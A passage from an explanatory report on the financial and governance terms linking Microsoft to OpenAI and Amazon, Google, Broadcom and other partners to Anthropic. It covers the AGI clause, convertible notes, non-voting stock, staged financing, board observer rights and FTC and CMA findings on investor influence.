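The companies have also only partly defined in public which revenue OpenAI has to share. In February, they said that the revenue share had always covered sales through OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. They did not say whether OpenAI pays on the full price or on what is left after the other provider takes its cut. If a customer paid Amazon $100 for an OpenAI model and Amazon kept $30 (an invented figure), Microsoft's 20% share would be $20 if calculated on the full price and $14 if calculated on the remainder.

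Even so, the revenue share is probably the smaller part of what OpenAI pays Microsoft. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to 24matins. OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter was probably no more than about $12.5 billion, so Microsoft's one-fifth share would be at most about $2.5 billion. Microsoft does not publish the split, but most of the rest must have been for Azure, which the cap does not cover.

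Under the October 2025 terms, a finding by the panel that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have saved OpenAI about $10 billion a year, based on its revenue a year later, and cost Microsoft the same amount. Since April 2026, neither company has had that financial stake in the panel's decision.

### The limits on Microsoft's own models

In October 2025, Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so the earlier contract must have restricted this in some way. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". This appears to mean a limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to train such a model. The companies did not publish a number, but OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

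The limit therefore allowed Microsoft to match the best models of 2025, but it could have prevented Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to overtake OpenAI a few years later, once the whole industry was training larger models. The limit looks more like protection against a competitor than a safety measure, especially since it did not apply to anything Microsoft built without OpenAI's technology.

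It is unknown whether the thresholds still apply. The companies did not mention them in February or April 2026. As with the research rules, their absence from an amendment suggests that they remain in force. But they were supposed to apply only until a declaration of AGI. If the companies have abandoned the process for declaring it, they would have needed to set a new end date or drop the thresholds.

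In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models that its AI division had developed in-house, for uses including coding, image editing and speech. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, attributes them to the rewritten agreement, which left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. The thresholds would affect these models or their successors only if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build them, and it has not said publicly whether it did.

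### Did the clause protect anything?

The clause followed from OpenAI's stated purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Nadella testified that Microsoft is a for-profit company with a responsibility to its shareholders. If OpenAI was going to build the most powerful technology in the world, it made sense to let a nonprofit board decide what to do with it and to give a commercial partner no automatic right to a copy. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the clause working as written. In his scenario, OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and ends the relationship, and the investors have no recourse because they agreed to those terms.

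On this view, the companies gave up something valuable, because the board could once have kept AGI away from Microsoft by finding that OpenAI had achieved it. Under the published terms, Microsoft is entitled to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however capable they become. Microsoft's efforts to remove the clause are evidence that it took the risk seriously, even though Nadella doubted that AGI was achievable. The same restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so there is also no limit on what Microsoft can earn from any profits AGI brings to OpenAI.

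But the clause had serious weaknesses as a safety device. It restricted what Microsoft could do with AGI but left OpenAI free to sell AGI itself, as quickly and carelessly as it liked. It also had no effect until AGI was declared, so Microsoft would have had full rights to a model just short of AGI, which could be extremely dangerous. After a declaration, Microsoft would still have had its know-how and probably the previous generation of models, which would have given it a good start on building its own AGI.

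OpenAI would also have found the clause difficult to use. Microsoft stood to lose billions of dollars from a declaration, so it would have had strong reason to challenge one in court, where the vague definition would have helped it. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for much of its computing power, so a board that cut Microsoft off would have risked the delays and shortages that make hold-up threats effective. The panel might have made a declaration easier to defend, but by the time the companies agreed to create it, the licence already covered AGI.

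The clause seems to have been more useful in negotiations. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and Microsoft wanted to be sure of keeping its access to OpenAI's technology. In October they traded one for the other. No public document shows that OpenAI threatened to declare AGI to get better terms, but it would not have needed to, since Microsoft knew what a declaration would do.

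This use made the clause less reliable as a protection. OpenAI's leaders had a commercial reason to believe that AGI was close, and Microsoft had one to believe that it was far away, so others had little reason to treat either company's opinion as a warning. Because the clause was valuable to Microsoft, OpenAI could trade it away for something it wanted more. The published terms did not require anyone to consider whether the world would be less safe without it.

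The AGI clause was probably never workable as written, and removing it reduced safety less than its 2019 wording would suggest. An OpenAI director who thinks a new model is too dangerous to share can no longer point to a contract that keeps it from Microsoft, and has to rely on the "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025. These could protect better, because they cover how Microsoft handles a powerful model, whether or not anyone agrees it is AGI. That depends on what the guardrails require, who checks them, and whether OpenAI can withhold a model if Microsoft does not comply, none of which the companies have published.

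## What terms came with Amazon's and Google's money for Anthropic?

The terms Anthropic has published for Amazon and Google mostly cover shares, loans and the conditions for further payments, whereas Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology. Anthropic published the terms in October and November 2026, as it prepared to list on the stock market. After the listing, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of Anthropic, but neither had an ordinary shareholder's vote.

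### How the stakes grew

Amazon bought its $8 billion of convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes. Google also held convertible notes, which have since become shares. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock under a March 2026 agreement, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under an agreement that April.

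Both agreements also provided for later investment. Amazon said it could invest up to $20 billion more under the deal that included Anthropic's long-term AWS commitment, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. Anthropic drew on these promises almost immediately. Its $65 billion Series H round in May included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon supplied $5 billion of this, and Google probably supplied the other $10 billion. In its announcement that month, Anthropic (2026) called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

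Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 each. Google bought another $10 billion of stock at that price in a private sale. Amazon bought none, but some of its notes converted into shares. The final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in total and Google about $33 billion.

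Those percentages were slightly out of date within a day because the banks running the offering used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Amazon's stake fell to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%.

### Shares without a vote

Amazon and Google hold only Class N shares, Anthropic's non-voting stock. An unaffiliated buyer of those shares would generally get voting stock, so the two companies give up their own votes without having to accept a lower resale price.

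Class N stock limits what a partner can do as a shareholder. Amazon cannot use its shares to support a friendly board candidate or oppose a proposal that ordinary shareholders vote on. The stock does not reward Anthropic for faster growth or for using a particular chip.

A large shareholder can still have influence because it can sell its shares. Amazon holds 1.94 billion shares, more than the 1.13 billion that Anthropic and some earlier shareholders sold in the offering. If Amazon sold quickly, it would probably push the price down, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. But carrying out such a threat would also cost Amazon heavily on any shares it had not yet sold.

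Non-voting stock also affects what a company has to disclose. Prospectuses have sections on major shareholders and related parties, and inclusion in them depends on holdings of voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that those sections of Anthropic's prospectus therefore left out Amazon and Google, even though Anthropic's dealings with them were among its largest. Anthropic described the investments elsewhere in the document, and its November 17 amendment gave projected percentages for both stakes.

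### Amazon's convertible notes

Amazon made its early investments in Anthropic through notes that convert into a number of shares the two companies agreed on years ago. The price is about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some of the notes converted into preferred stock around the time of Anthropic's Series G funding round. The remaining notes had a face value of $6.2 billion just before the IPO.

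These notes could convert into 1.84 billion shares at an average of about $3.37 each, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). At the offering price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times what Amazon had lent for them. Both companies had valued the notes at less than that at the end of September.

The notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so the debt grows in Anthropic's accounts whenever the company becomes more valuable. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. It did not have to pay that amount in cash. The notes carry no interest, and their conversion does not depend on Anthropic's revenue or its choice of chips.

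### How a 12% cap produced a 14.6% stake

The October filing limited Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, and each investor could waive its own limit. Three weeks later, the final prospectus gave a figure of 14.6% for Amazon, even though it states that Amazon "has elected not to waive" its limit.

The cap limited the conversion of Amazon's notes. Amazon could claim 1.84 billion shares through them but received only 293 million at the IPO. The claim to the other 1.55 billion remained as debt, which the contracts call rollover notes. Amazon's preferred stock also became 1.64 billion ordinary Class N shares, bringing its total to 1.94 billion.

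The 14.6% and the 12% probably use different share totals. The prospectus divided Amazon's shares by the 13.2 billion outstanding after the offering and the private sale. If Amazon converted as many notes as its cap allowed, its 1.94 billion shares were 12% of about 16.1 billion. That is plausible if the cap also counts some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees' stock options. Cape Fear Advisors counted every such promise, including Amazon's rollover notes, and arrived at 18.1 billion.

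This explanation is an inference from the share numbers, but the simpler alternatives do not fit them. If the cap counted only the 13.2 billion outstanding shares, Amazon's preferred stock alone would have brought Amazon to 12.4%, and none of the notes could have converted. If the cap ignored the preferred stock, the notes could have produced nearly 1.6 billion shares, more than five times as many as they did.

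Google's 13.4% was below its cap even on the narrower count. If it had gone over, Google would have bought fewer shares under its purchase agreement and put the rest of the money into a rollover note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google bought the full $10 billion of shares.

Anthropic cannot rely on the cap to keep an investor's stake small, because the investor can waive it. The cap is more useful to an investor that wants to limit its own stake. It also has little effect on control, because an investor that exceeded it would receive more Class N shares and still have no ordinary vote.

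### If Amazon converted everything

Full conversion would give Amazon 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, according to the final prospectus. After the banks' extra purchase, that stake would be about 23.4%. The 23.8% reported by Technopolis News came from the November 17 filing, before Anthropic set the offering's price and size.

The additional shares were worth about $128 billion at the IPO price. Issuing them would reduce every other shareholder's percentage stake by about a tenth, so Google's would fall from 13.3% to 11.9%.

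Amazon can get some of these shares without waiving its cap. At the end of each quarter, rollover notes convert if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic creates room when it issues shares to others. Amazon also has some protection if the stock collapses. The conversion price is the lowest of the original price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so below about $3.37 a share Amazon would receive more shares for the same debt.

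Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by the time they mature. Amazon would have little reason to let that happen if the share price stayed near its current level, because it could waive the cap and convert the rollover notes into shares worth many times their face value of roughly $5 billion.

### Amazon's right of set-off

According to the October filing, Amazon can also choose how Anthropic repays the older notes. At maturity, Amazon can take cash or subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (known as set-off).

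Amazon regularly owes Anthropic money because its cloud marketplace collects customers' payments for Claude and passes them on after taking a fee. If the set-off right covers those payments, Amazon could keep some of them. For example, if Anthropic hypothetically owed Amazon $5 billion and Amazon held $3 billion of customers' payments, Amazon could keep the $3 billion and have only $2 billion left to collect. Another lender owed the same amount would have to seek all of it from Anthropic.

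Amazon's right of set-off would be most valuable to it if Anthropic were running out of money, because Amazon could recover part of its loan without waiting for Anthropic to pay. Using it could also make a crisis worse, since Anthropic would lose income from a major sales channel just when it needed cash. As long as the shares are worth many times the debt, Amazon has much more to gain from converting the notes. Set-off protects Amazon as a lender but gives Anthropic no incentive to grow faster or use more of Amazon's chips.

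### Money that arrives in stages

Google's March agreement offered Anthropic up to $20 billion beyond the stock Google had already bought. Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, but only if it meets revenue targets for the previous twelve months and conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies. Zinner reports that Google can defer the part that depends on revenue.

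Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past. They should have little effect on its plans if it beats them comfortably, but they would make delaying a product more expensive if it might narrowly miss them. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it filed, so the public cannot tell how easily it meets them. US securities rules allow this for information that a company considers confidential and not material to investors.

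Anthropic can draw Amazon's remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it reaches computing capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon, which gives it an incentive to take more of Amazon's capacity. Anthropic redacted these capacity figures too. The milestones may also depend on how quickly Amazon builds data centres. If so, a delay could leave Anthropic waiting for both the servers and the next payment.

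Amazon is due to receive shares for each payment, as long as the shares fit under its cap. Its notes had apparently used up the remaining room under the cap by November. Some or all of the next $5 billion may therefore be an interest-free loan, unless Amazon waives the cap or Anthropic issues more shares to others.

AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, made a similar deal in July 2026. It promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

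In April, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of additional capacity based on Google's TPUs would depend on Anthropic's "continued commercial performance", according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*. A supplier has an ordinary reason to want this condition, to avoid building expensive equipment for a customer that may be unable to pay. But it also means that slower sales could reduce Anthropic's computing power as well as its income.

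### Broadcom's loans for chip rent

Broadcom leases AI chips and related equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. When a quarterly payment is due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for some of the rent and pay that part later, so it never receives the loan in cash. Cape Fear Advisors puts the total rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover around a third of it.

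The interest rate is normally 9% a year, but it is 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of postponed rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%.

Broadcom's notes are much more restrictive than Amazon's. Anthropic can use them only to pay for Broadcom equipment, so they make Broadcom's chips easier to afford but don't help Anthropic rent anyone else's. Amazon's notes carry no interest, but they have become extremely valuable to Amazon because they convert into shares at an old price. Broadcom earns its return mainly from interest and from having a customer for its chips.

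Broadcom is also taking a large risk, because it might lose both the money it lent and a major customer if Anthropic could not pay. Anthropic's filing acknowledged that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). For example, Anthropic might want to switch to a cheaper chip, while Broadcom, which leases it chips and lends it money, would want it to keep using Broadcom's.

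In October, other lenders took on some of the cost of Anthropic's chips. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. They expect deliveries to begin in 2027. The banks are arranging the safer loans, which have the first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone has committed money to the riskier ones. Broadcom is supporting the future value of the equipment, up to the amount of the safer loans. This protects those lenders if the chips are worth less than expected, but exposes Broadcom to the price of used AI chips.

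### The $26 billion private sale

Seven companies bought Class N stock directly from Anthropic alongside the IPO. Google and Nvidia spent $10 billion each, AMD spent $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron spent $1 billion each. TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the world's most advanced chips, spent $500 million. Together they received 313 million shares, about 2.4% of Anthropic.

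The buyers paid the same $83 per share as the public. Anthropic did not owe its banks the usual commission on these shares. The buyers did not have to promise to hold them for a set period, although US securities rules restrict the resale of shares from private sales.

Investors had already offered much of the money. Google's purchase reduced the further financing available under its March agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards the $5 billion it had promised in July. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), these two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Cape Fear Advisors suggests that Nvidia's $10 billion may have fulfilled a 2025 pledge. If it did, at most $3.5 billion of the sale was new money.

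Even so, the sale gave Anthropic more freedom. Google can no longer defer the $10 billion it has paid, and Anthropic does not have to install any chips before receiving AMD's first $2.5 billion. The suppliers also now own shares that will lose value if they damage Anthropic's business. This restrains Microsoft and Nvidia only weakly, because their share purchases are small compared with the rest of their businesses.

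### What the money rewards

The table sorts the main terms by what they encourage Anthropic to do. The amounts are those that remained after the IPO, except for the completed private sale.

| Term | Partner | Amount or limit | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class N stock | Amazon, Google and other partners | About 14.5% and 13.3% of the company for Amazon and Google | Neither growth nor chip use |
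| Rollover notes | Amazon | 1.55 billion shares if they all convert | Neither |
| Ownership cap | Amazon and Google | 12% and 14.99% | Neither |
| Set-off | Amazon | Debt from its older notes | Neither |
| Further financing until 2030 | Google | Up to $10 billion | Revenue growth, plus conditions in other compute agreements |
| Financing in $5 billion steps | Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Use of Amazon's computing capacity |
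| Further stock purchases | AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and use of AMD's chips |
| Notes for rent | Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in total | Use of equipment leased from Broadcom |
| November private sale | Seven companies | $26 billion, already paid | Neither, after payment |

Google, Amazon and AMD could still provide $27.5 billion if Anthropic meets their conditions. That is less than a quarter of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the IPO and private sale. The partners would receive shares or debt in return, so if Anthropic missed a milestone, it would lose the funding but wouldn't have to issue the shares or take on the debt. A public company can also look for other buyers for its shares, which makes these conditions easier to resist than they would have been in 2023.

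They could become harder to resist again. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and it may need much more money later. If its share price fell sharply, selling stock to the public would become less attractive and the partners' promises would be worth more. Broadcom's notes are larger than the other three offers combined, but Anthropic cannot use them to move to another supplier.

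Zinner cautions that a right in a supplier's contract does not show that the supplier has used it. The same caution applies to gaps in the payments. Anthropic had drawn none of the further $20 billion in Google's agreement by June 30, 2026. Google had the right to defer some of that money, but Anthropic may not have needed it yet.

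## Which board seats and information rights do investors hold, and what have regulators found?

Amazon and Google generally cannot vote their Anthropic shares, but investors can also influence a company by having a representative at board meetings, or through a contract that gives them information or a conversation with management before an important decision. Most of what the public knows about these rights at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from two competition regulators, the US FTC and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which both obtained the companies' contracts and internal documents.

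### Directors, observers and contractual rights

A company's directors vote on its budget, strategy and major deals, and they can dismiss its chief executive. They owe legal duties to the company even if an investor appointed them. A board observer attends meetings and receives board papers but has no vote. Observers usually owe the company only what they have agreed to in writing, such as confidentiality. An observer who works for an investor is therefore freer than a director to put that investor's interests first.

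Observers can still affect decisions. Many boards let them speak, and directors may be less frank about a supplier's prices or delays when one of its employees is listening. The board can ask the observer to leave for part of a meeting, but the observer may then infer that directors are discussing something the supplier might not like.

Rights to information, consultation or consent work outside the boardroom, and only a consent right lets an investor block a decision.

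US law is stricter about shared directors than about any of these. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where they compete only on a small scale. Its wording does not mention observers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build models that compete with the labs', which gives them a legal reason to prefer an observer or a contract to a board seat. The ban would still allow a chipmaker that does not compete with a lab to place an executive on the lab's board.

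### Microsoft at OpenAI

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI in 2019 and 2021 gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never appointed one, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless shared a director for more than three years, the FTC noted. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both boards until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. He was not Microsoft's formal appointee, because Microsoft never used its right to appoint one. But a director of both companies owes duties to both, and those duties conflict when the companies negotiate with each other. The usual remedy is for the director to sit out such discussions. Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023, while Hoffman was still on both boards. CNBC reported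 that he left OpenAI's board to avoid potential conflicts of interest, though these did not necessarily involve Microsoft, because he also invested in AI start-ups.

Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's nonprofit board in December 2023, after the crisis over Altman's dismissal, and gave it up in July 2024. Press reports connected the withdrawal with antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft could no longer hear the directors' discussions directly, but it kept much of the benefit of the role. According to the FTC, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and that regular stakeholder meetings would strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

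By January 2025, the nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent, and Microsoft had no right to appoint any of them. The CMA's description predates the October 2025 restructuring, so Microsoft's rights may have changed since.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Google signed a side letter with Anthropic in October 2022 and a new version in August 2024. A side letter is a private agreement that gives one investor extra terms. It allowed Google to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), but Google had no right to a board seat. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial interest in the company, elects members of its board. Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, no trustee had ever worked at Google.

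Amazon had similar rights to consult and advise, and could also raise concerns about significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA did not list a board seat among Amazon's rights. A separate CMA summary includes one right that is redacted in the full decision. If anyone sought to take control of Anthropic, Amazon had to be told first and would have a set period to make a counteroffer.

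This right could have put off other bidders, who would know that their offer might only prompt a higher one from Amazon, but it did not allow Amazon to block a sale. The right matters less now because Anthropic's founders hold their votes through a company called Founder LLC. Shortly before the IPO, EconoTimes reported that Founder LLC would have 50.1% of the voting power, so an outsider could hardly take control without the founders' agreement.

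Amazon and Google may no longer have all the rights that the CMA described in 2024. Investors' side letters often end when a company lists its shares, but cloud contracts are separate and would normally continue, along with any reporting they require.

### How the FTC studied the partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions and produce documents without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC used this power in January 2024 to order the three cloud companies and two labs to provide information, which they did until September. Staff also used public reporting up to January 2025. The FTC says all five commissioners voted to let staff publish the results.

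The study is valuable because much of its evidence comes from documents executives wrote for one another. But staff had to protect the companies' confidential information, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. Still, Anthropic was the lab in two of the three partnerships, so any finding about "multiple" partnerships must apply to at least one of Anthropic's.

Staff found that multiple partnerships restricted the lab's ability to share benefits with other cloud companies. Both of Anthropic's partnerships were officially non-exclusive at the time, so a lab can be free to use several clouds and still have to favour one in some respects. One cloud company's "core ask" of a lab was to get new models at the same time as they became available elsewhere. It also wanted equal treatment on features, prices and marketing, and for the lab's salespeople to earn as much for a sale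 through its cloud as for other sales. Staff did not disclose how many of these requests the lab accepted.

Some of the companies also recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its lab partner outright, while others were less receptive to the idea. Staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company rights to consult or advise the lab's leaders. The CMA's decisions show that both Amazon and Google had such rights.

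### What the cloud companies could learn

Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. The cloud companies could also see detailed specifications of the labs' models and the methods used to develop and test them. At least one partnership allowed the companies to exchange employees. One company described these embedded staff as "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge about technology and intellectual property.

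At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In a document quoted in an FTC blog post, a cloud company wrote that working with a lab would help it learn the "art" of refining such models more quickly.

At least one cloud company could also see detailed business information, including how many customers its partner lab had and how the lab's own API was performing. In at least one case, the contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. A cloud company already knows what customers buy through its own marketplace because it bills them, but without a partnership it would not normally know how much the lab was selling directly or through a rival cloud.

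Cloud companies need some of this information for ordinary reasons. They need to know how much computing their largest customers will want so they can decide where to build data centres, and one cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for this purpose. The labs also received useful help, including engineering support and advice on fixing technical problems.

But this knowledge can shift power toward the cloud company. In Emerson's terms, a cloud company that learns to build a strong model of its own depends less on the lab, while the lab may need the cloud company's servers as much as before. Nadella claimed in November 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. If he was right, a break with OpenAI would have hurt Microsoft much less than its reliance on OpenAI's models would suggest.

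The study has less information on how the companies used what they learned. In its blog post, the FTC listed a question for future work about how the cloud companies share information between their AI developers, investment teams and cloud staff. Strict internal barriers would make it harder for a cloud company to use a lab's secrets to compete with that lab. At least one company planned to train on a partner's outputs, which is evidence that it intended to use its access for its own models, though the contract may have allowed this.

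### The partial dissents

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the report's fifth section, which discusses how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the partnerships. He told readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

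This is a reasonable criticism, and staff wrote that they had not analysed the effects on competition. It applies to claims such as their suggestion that a lab might have to stay with its investor's cloud to receive further investment, but not to their account of the contracts and internal documents, which both commissioners thought worth publishing. Ferguson also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to blunt competition from them.

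Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the report "leaves no doubt" that the three cloud companies play a significant part in shaping AI products and markets. She also asked whether contracts between these companies might include terms or design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see, a question staff had not studied. Her concern was free speech, but a partner could use the same kind of term to make a lab's safeguards stricter or looser.

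### The UK test for material influence

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where one company can in practice determine another's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, where it can affect the other's policy but not determine it. "Policy" here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

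The CMA can review a deal that gives a company any of these levels of control, or moves it from a lower level to a higher one. It considers votes, board seats and whether a lab depends on a partner for money, computing power or distribution. The deal must also meet a UK size test. When the CMA examined Anthropic's partnerships, either Anthropic's UK revenue had to be above £70 million, or Anthropic and the partner together had to account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed or its main facts become known.

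### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

In December 2023, the CMA began examining whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence since 2019. The acknowledgment carried little risk because the CMA's deadline to review the 2019 deal had passed, and it made it harder to argue that a later deal had first given Microsoft that influence.

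OpenAI initially told the CMA's inquiry that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. But in September 2024, it described the leverage Microsoft could have through five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using it. OpenAI was then planning the restructuring that needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. The CMA also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on either company's account.

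Those documents showed much more influence than Microsoft's formal rights suggest. Most of its veto rights were standard protections for a financial investor, but its executives had regular contact with OpenAI's senior management. The CMA found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. It also found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of computing power. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. The published decision leaves out most of the details because the companies considered them confidential.

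The CMA also examined contract terms under which OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. The published decision does not establish whether Microsoft objected, so Microsoft may have influenced the outcome, or the deal may have failed for other reasons. Apple also approached OpenAI in early 2023, about adding ChatGPT features to its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal, which went ahead.

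OpenAI also showed signs of independence from Microsoft. In August 2023, it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's business customers. In October 2024, it raised $6.6 billion from several investors, including Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. In January 2025, Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which allowed OpenAI to plan data centres with other partners.

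In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI, but not the power to determine its policy. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing, so an earlier decision might have gone the other way. Macfarlanes, a law firm that analysed the inquiry, noted that the partnership had changed during the investigation.

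Some critics thought politics had affected the outcome. The CMA announced its decision one day after formally opening the merger inquiry, while the government was pressing regulators to support economic growth. Foxglove, a campaign group, called the decision a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The one-day gap is weak evidence for this, because the CMA had already spent 15 months on the case. Its detailed criticism of Microsoft's influence also does not read like an attempt to clear the company.

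### Google's and Amazon's influence over Anthropic

In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It gave several reasons:

- Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might want different things from Anthropic.
- Anthropic bought computing power from both Google and Amazon and sold Claude through several channels.
- Google's compute, distribution and funding agreements did not require Anthropic to get its consent before acting.
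- The two companies were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters.

The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. After the decision, a Google spokesperson said that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers and that Google did not demand exclusive technology rights, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*.

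This is fairly strong evidence about 2024, since regular deference to Google would probably have left some trace in internal documents, but it is weaker evidence about ideas that managers dropped before writing them down. It is also out of date, because Google's investment has since grown more than tenfold. Anthropic has also gained more suppliers and far more revenue in that time, so Google's influence has not necessarily grown with its investment.

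The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies had a combined share of at least 25%. However, it said that Amazon's consultation and advice rights could, in principle, contribute to such influence.

### Why "no merger" does not mean "no influence"

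In all three UK inquiries, the CMA concluded that it could not review the partnership as a merger, but its reasons were very different.

| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Why there was no merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | No conclusion | Too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | No material influence | Google had not reached the lowest level of control |
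| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | High degree of material influence | No increase to de facto control |

Only the Google decision is evidence that a partner lacked influence. The Microsoft decision is evidence that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Material influence covers a wide range, and Microsoft's could grow from the bottom of that range to near the top without creating a new merger for the CMA to review. The CMA had not investigated the original 2019 deal because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft told the CMA about its new agreement in early 2023, the CMA again took no action because it thought Microsoft's level of control had not changed. A partner that invests early can therefore gain much influence without facing a merger review.

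The CMA warned against treating its Microsoft decision as approval. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, stressed that the decision was only about jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA and the FTC were looking mainly for effects on competition. Neither set out to learn whether a partner had changed a lab's safety testing or delayed a release, so their lack of findings on these questions is not evidence either way.

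### Google's stake in the US search case

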